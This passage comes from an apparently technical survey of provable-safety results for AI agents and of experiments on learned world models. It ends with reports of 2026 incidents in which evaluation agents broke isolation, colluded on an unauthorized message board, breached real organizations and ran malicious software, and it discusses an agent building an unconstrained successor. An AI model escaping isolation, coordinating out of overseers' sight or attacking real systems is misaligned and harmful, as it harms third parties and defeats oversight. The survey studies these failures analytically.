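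These figures are upper limits, so the agent might ask far less often. But the safety theorem itself implies that the agent must ask a great deal. A program can recognize the event "this is step t", which has never happened before step t. If the event's description is short enough for the theorem to cover it, the agent can't follow its own policy at that step. If counting the steps takes 20 of the 100 bits, the other 80 can specify any number up to about 10^20, so a mentor has to act at each of the first 10^20 steps. Covering only events of up to 40 bits would leave roughly the first 5,000 steps to the mentors. That is tolerable, but 40 bits are enough to describe only a few of the disasters that worry people.

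Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any setting of L suits real tasks. Their agent is also uncomputable. Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper shows how to limit the protection to events that a program can recognize quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a result has a short description but requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent can't achieve it either. More capable mentors would help if someone could verify that they were safe. The mentors also have to avoid the bad event in situations that other policies created, which may be harder than avoiding it when they act alone.

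Lastly, Ebtekar and Cohen worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can recognize, from the agent's history, the action that creates the successor.

### Bounding harm from the posterior

Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a Bayesian posterior to limit the probability of harm without a mentor. Each theory i in their class gives a probability of harm for every action the agent might take. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

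true probability of harm ≤ max over i of [P(i | data)·P(harm | i)] / (δ·P(true theory))

The P in the denominator is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The inequality follows because the true theory is also one of the candidates in the maximum. In a sharper version, an overseer discards theories whose posterior probability is below a cutoff and takes the highest probability of harm among the rest. If the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is never discarded, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

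The prior must give the true theory a positive weight, and calculating the limit requires knowing how small that weight could be. The data must come from the true theory, though the observations may depend on one another. Somebody must also define harm, which is not necessary for the pessimistic agent or Golden Handcuffs.

With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, the formula multiplies the bracket by 100,000. If the data have lowered the posterior probability of every theory that predicts harm to below 10^(−8), the limit on the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. If the true theory instead has a weight of 2^(−1000), as a 1,000-bit environment has in the universal mixture, the multiplier is about 10^303.

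The result covers actions the agent has never tried, but it doesn't make the model accurate about them. In the lever example, with equal weights on G and B, the limit for the left lever is zero. For the right lever, the formula gives 100, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1, and pulling the left lever never changes that figure. An overseer who enforced the limit would forbid the right lever in both worlds, which prevents the disaster in B but gives up the better lever in G.

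| Result | When the agent asks | What the theorem guarantees | Premise about the mentor | Premise about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A remaining hypothesis says the advisor would never take the action | Average regret tends to 0 as the horizon grows | Never enters traps, and sometimes acts optimally | Finite, and one of N known hypotheses |
| Mentee | It expects to learn from watching | At least the mentor's value in the limit, but no overall safety | Policy in a known class; safe when exploring | Computable |
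| Pessimistic agent | The mentor may do much better, or the worst case is zero | Probably never the first to cause an event in the chosen class | Policy in a known class; safe if the agent is to be safe | In a countable class, with rewards above a positive minimum |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The input is unfamiliar, or at random | Extra chance of catastrophe tends to 0 | Policy in a learnable class; almost always safe | Local generalization |
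| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The state is unfamiliar, or at random | Average loss against the mentor tends to 0, even with traps | Policy in a learnable class | Visible states, with local generalization |
| Golden Handcuffs | The expected value is −1 or less, or at random | Never the first to cause an event simple enough for L | Never causes the bad event | Computable, with rewards from 0 to 1 |
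| Bengio and colleagues | Never | A limit on the probability of harm, with confidence 1 − δ | None | True theory in the class, with a known minimum weight |

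## Experiments with learned models, and incidents with deployed agents

No computer can run AIXI, Inq or Mentee exactly, but researchers have tested approximations of some of these agents in small simulated worlds. Other researchers have trained neural networks on data from a known source, so they could check what the networks had learned. Each experiment meets some of the theorems' assumptions and breaks others.

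### Agents on a grid

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a simulated grid without traps. One cell held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered it. On a 10-by-10 grid, averaged over 50 runs, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse.

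The likely reason is that every agent planned only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew a world in which the dispenser was further away than that, no plan offered any reward, so the agent moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still matter. The theorem about Thompson sampling assumes a planner that takes them into account, which the six-step planner did not.

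Inq has a stronger guarantee than BayesExp, but this test showed no benefit from it. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring well on a grid just means visiting new cells.

The grid on which Mentee beat these three agents also had traps, and the three agents explored until they fell into one. The theorem about curious agents doesn't strictly cover these approximations, which consider only grids, but the result matches its prediction.

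Cohen and colleagues ensured realizability by design. For each cell, every agent started with equal probabilities for an empty space, a wall, a dispenser and a trap, so the existence and effects of traps were built into its model from the start. Mentee's hypotheses also included the real mentor among 15^100 possible mentors, each of whom picks at random from a fixed set of directions in each cell.

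Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, which the other agents lacked, so its success is clearer evidence for the value of that knowledge than for the value of its rule for when to ask. A fairer test of the rule would add an agent that asks the same mentor for help as often as Mentee does, but at random. The help sometimes set Mentee back, because the mentor led it away from a dispenser it had already found and the approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

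### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to teach neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time.

Training minimized the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the symbol that comes next. If the sequences come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture. A network that reached this minimum would therefore update its predictions by Bayes' rule as it read a new sequence, even though its weights would no longer change.

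Grau-Moya and colleagues used a programming language with seven instructions and limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. Training covered 64 million sequences. They tried five kinds of network in three sizes, including the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

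Nobody can compute the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor on these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it. They took the program behind each sequence, removed redundant instructions and used the prior probability of the shortened version. Every kind of network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks did better. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor's loss would usually be below the limit too, because it adds up the weights of all the programs that print the same sequence.

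A second test used variable-order Markov sources, in which the probabilities for the next bit depend on the bits just before it, and how many of them matter varies with the context. A known algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for this class. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close or equalled it. The usual limit on a Bayesian predictor's total error should therefore also apply to the network, at least approximately, for sources in this class.

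It applies only up to the length of the training sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. A network that fails beyond its training length loses the most useful part of Solomonoff's guarantee, which is that errors eventually become rare.

Transformers trained on the random programs also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as evidence of reusable patterns, but say they can't guarantee the networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense. Random programs also rarely do anything like the tasks people care about.

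### What a small training error can hide

The remaining gap between the trained network and the ideal mixture matters for the theorem. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) supplies part of a theory of predictors that only approximate the mixture. It notes that *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2024 work, stresses the need for such a theory.

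Let η be the number of bits by which a network's expected log loss, summed over the whole sequence, exceeds that of the ideal mixture. If w is the mixture's weight for the true source, Li and Teng prove that the network's expected total squared error is at most about

1.1·[log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The first term is the familiar one. The second comes from the approximation and grows exponentially with the complexity of the source. For a source with a weight of 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, the limit is about 14 for the exact mixture and about 11,500 for the network.

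The second term is necessary, as an example shows. Suppose the exact mixture gives a probability of one in a million to an opening string that one particular source always produces. If we replace the next 10,000 predictions after that string with coin tosses, we add at most one bit of loss per step, and only when the string appears. The expected increase under the mixture is therefore at most 0.01 bits. But if that source generates the data, the altered predictor guesses at random for 10,000 steps.

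Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and say they checked them. This construction, at least, is easy to verify by hand.

A benchmark that draws its sources with the same weights as the training data would barely detect the damage, because the average excess error is at most η·ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. A model can therefore perform well on average and still fail completely in a rare situation.

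Training more often on the rare cases helps if someone knows which cases those are. Suppose a family of sources makes up a thousandth of the training mixture and η = 0.01. Li and Teng's limit on the network's average excess error over this family, compared with an ideal predictor built for the family alone, is then about 28. If the designer raises the family's share to a tenth and achieves the same η, the limit falls to about 3.

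A network trained on finite data may also give probability zero to an event that can occur but never appeared in training. It then lacks dominance, a property that Solomonoff's proof requires.

### Planners that pick out the errors

Li and Teng's average holds for tasks that arrive with fixed frequencies. A planner, however, chooses the situations that its model rates highly, so it is more likely to select a plan if the model overrates it.

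Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model correctly values 999 of them at 50, but it values a disastrous plan at 60 when its true value is 0. The average error is only 0.06 per plan, yet the planner chooses the disastrous plan every time. The simulation lemma excludes this case by assuming a small error for every policy, which a low average error in testing doesn't establish.

More search can make things worse even when no plan is disastrous. Suppose every plan is worth 50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate among 10 plans then averages about 58, among 1,000 plans about 66, and among a million about 74, but the chosen plan is still worth 50. The overestimate becomes harmful when the agent gives something up for the apparent gain, such as a plan it knows to be safe.

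### Taxi rides and detours

Forcing a network off its usual path is a direct way to look for such errors. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks trained on taxi rides. Each network received a starting point and destination that had not appeared together in training, then generated a route turn by turn.

If a network has a coherent map, it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same crossing on the way to the same destination. A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 100 per cent on this test when the comparison covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it included the longer continuations that can reveal a difference between two places.

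The same work applied a detour test to two networks that had learned the board game Othello. The test replaced a network's predicted move with another legal move, then let the network continue. The network trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. A plausible explanation is that strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship records contain little information about what follows those moves.

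This is the gap between on-policy and off-policy accuracy, in a network that observes data but takes no actions. Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data keep coming from the same source. That assumption fails once someone else starts choosing the moves, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) ran a severe detour test on 10,000 rides and also examined the network's internals. At each crossing before the destination, the test had a 0.75 probability of forcing the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, provided the ride could still reach its destination in the remaining moves. The network stopped at the right place on 63.6 per cent of rides. It made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent and stopped in the wrong place on nearly all the rest.

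The network kept an internal record of its position, and a single forced move did not immediately disrupt that record. Repeated forcing produced long, unlikely rides that went far from the destination, and the record weakened on those rides. Rides recovered when the experimenters edited the record.

This weakens the reading of the earlier result as evidence of a faulty map, because a network that fails a detour may have a usable map but lose track of its position on it. Either fault would leave a passenger in the wrong place, but the two need different repairs. The result also fits Li and Teng's analysis, since the failures occurred mostly on rides that training had made unlikely.

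### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' orbits would learn the short law that determines them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

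They then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had organized what it learned around Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to calculate the force. But this network predicted the forces poorly, even for our own solar system with 1 per cent of the true forces as training data.

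In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three left out distance, and none contained both masses. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

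The test may explain part of the failure. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The positions therefore give very little information about the planet's mass, one of the three quantities in the formula. That doesn't explain why most of the formulas left out distance, which the positions show.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in two simpler worlds, Othello and a line of five positions along which a token moves left and right. They gave each board or position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples and examined how it labelled the rest. A network that uses the state of the world should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and should be able to treat them differently if they don't. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the answers carry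 no information.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM without earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

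After training on 20 million Othello games, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and was worse at telling different boards apart. Yet every trained network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time.

The networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right legal moves. It had kept roughly what its original training objective required, much as a value-equivalent model may leave out an injured bystander who doesn't affect the reward. The lost information matters when the task changes, since networks that scored better on these tests also learned to answer new questions about the board more easily, such as which player has more pieces.

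These results don't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, which covers only predictions of what the learner observes. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, and its original data never included force. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and others did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. Their network had Newton's laws of motion built in, and these assumptions settled what the observations alone left open.

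The results weaken the argument that only predictions matter. An overseer who asks a trained network a new question about the world, such as whether a plan would hurt someone, depends on how the network extends what it knows, and the experiments show that a network can predict the next step accurately and still do this badly. The experiments used small networks in artificial worlds, so they don't show how often much larger systems fail in this way.

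### Two incidents in 2026

The experiments let researchers compare a network with a world they had built. The two incidents of 2026 involved far more capable agents and real computer systems. Both happened during evaluations that were not designed to test a theory of learning.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

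METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. On that reading, the harm came from gathering information. The information-gain measure that guides Inq and BayesExp does not account for such harm either. Knowing how the scoring works also helps an agent that seeks a higher score, so curiosity and reward-seeking are hard to separate here.

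A wrong model of the target system seems a less likely cause, since an agent needs fairly accurate beliefs about a computer system to break into it. But METR's judgement is an inference about motives, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions.

Some safety proofs assume that the agent is isolated. BoMAI's theorem, for example, assumes a perfectly sealed room. OpenAI's agents were not BoMAI, but the breach showed that isolation can fail while people are relying on it. When it does, a proof that assumes isolation gives no protection, even if the rest of it is sound.

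In the second case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The cause of the breach depends on what the models believed about their targets. If a model mistook a real organization for part of the exercise, its world model was wrong, and more accurate beliefs might have prevented the harm. If it recognized that the target was real and carried on, it acted badly despite an accurate world model. The breach looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model believed at the time.

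Good calibration wouldn't have been enough either. Suppose one evaluation in a thousand exposes real systems by mistake, and a model can't tell which evaluations do. If it is perfectly calibrated, it assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to its target being real. Whether it attacks depends on how heavily it weighs the possible harm against its score, and no theorem about prediction determines that weight. A model that stopped to ask whenever the probability was above zero would avoid the harm, but it would have to ask in every evaluation.

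Neither case confirms or refutes any of the theorems. The proofs assume a stated prior and hypothesis class, and large trained networks come with neither, so nobody could check whether the premises held. The incidents also don't give a rate, because that would require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong and an estimate of how many breaches nobody noticed.
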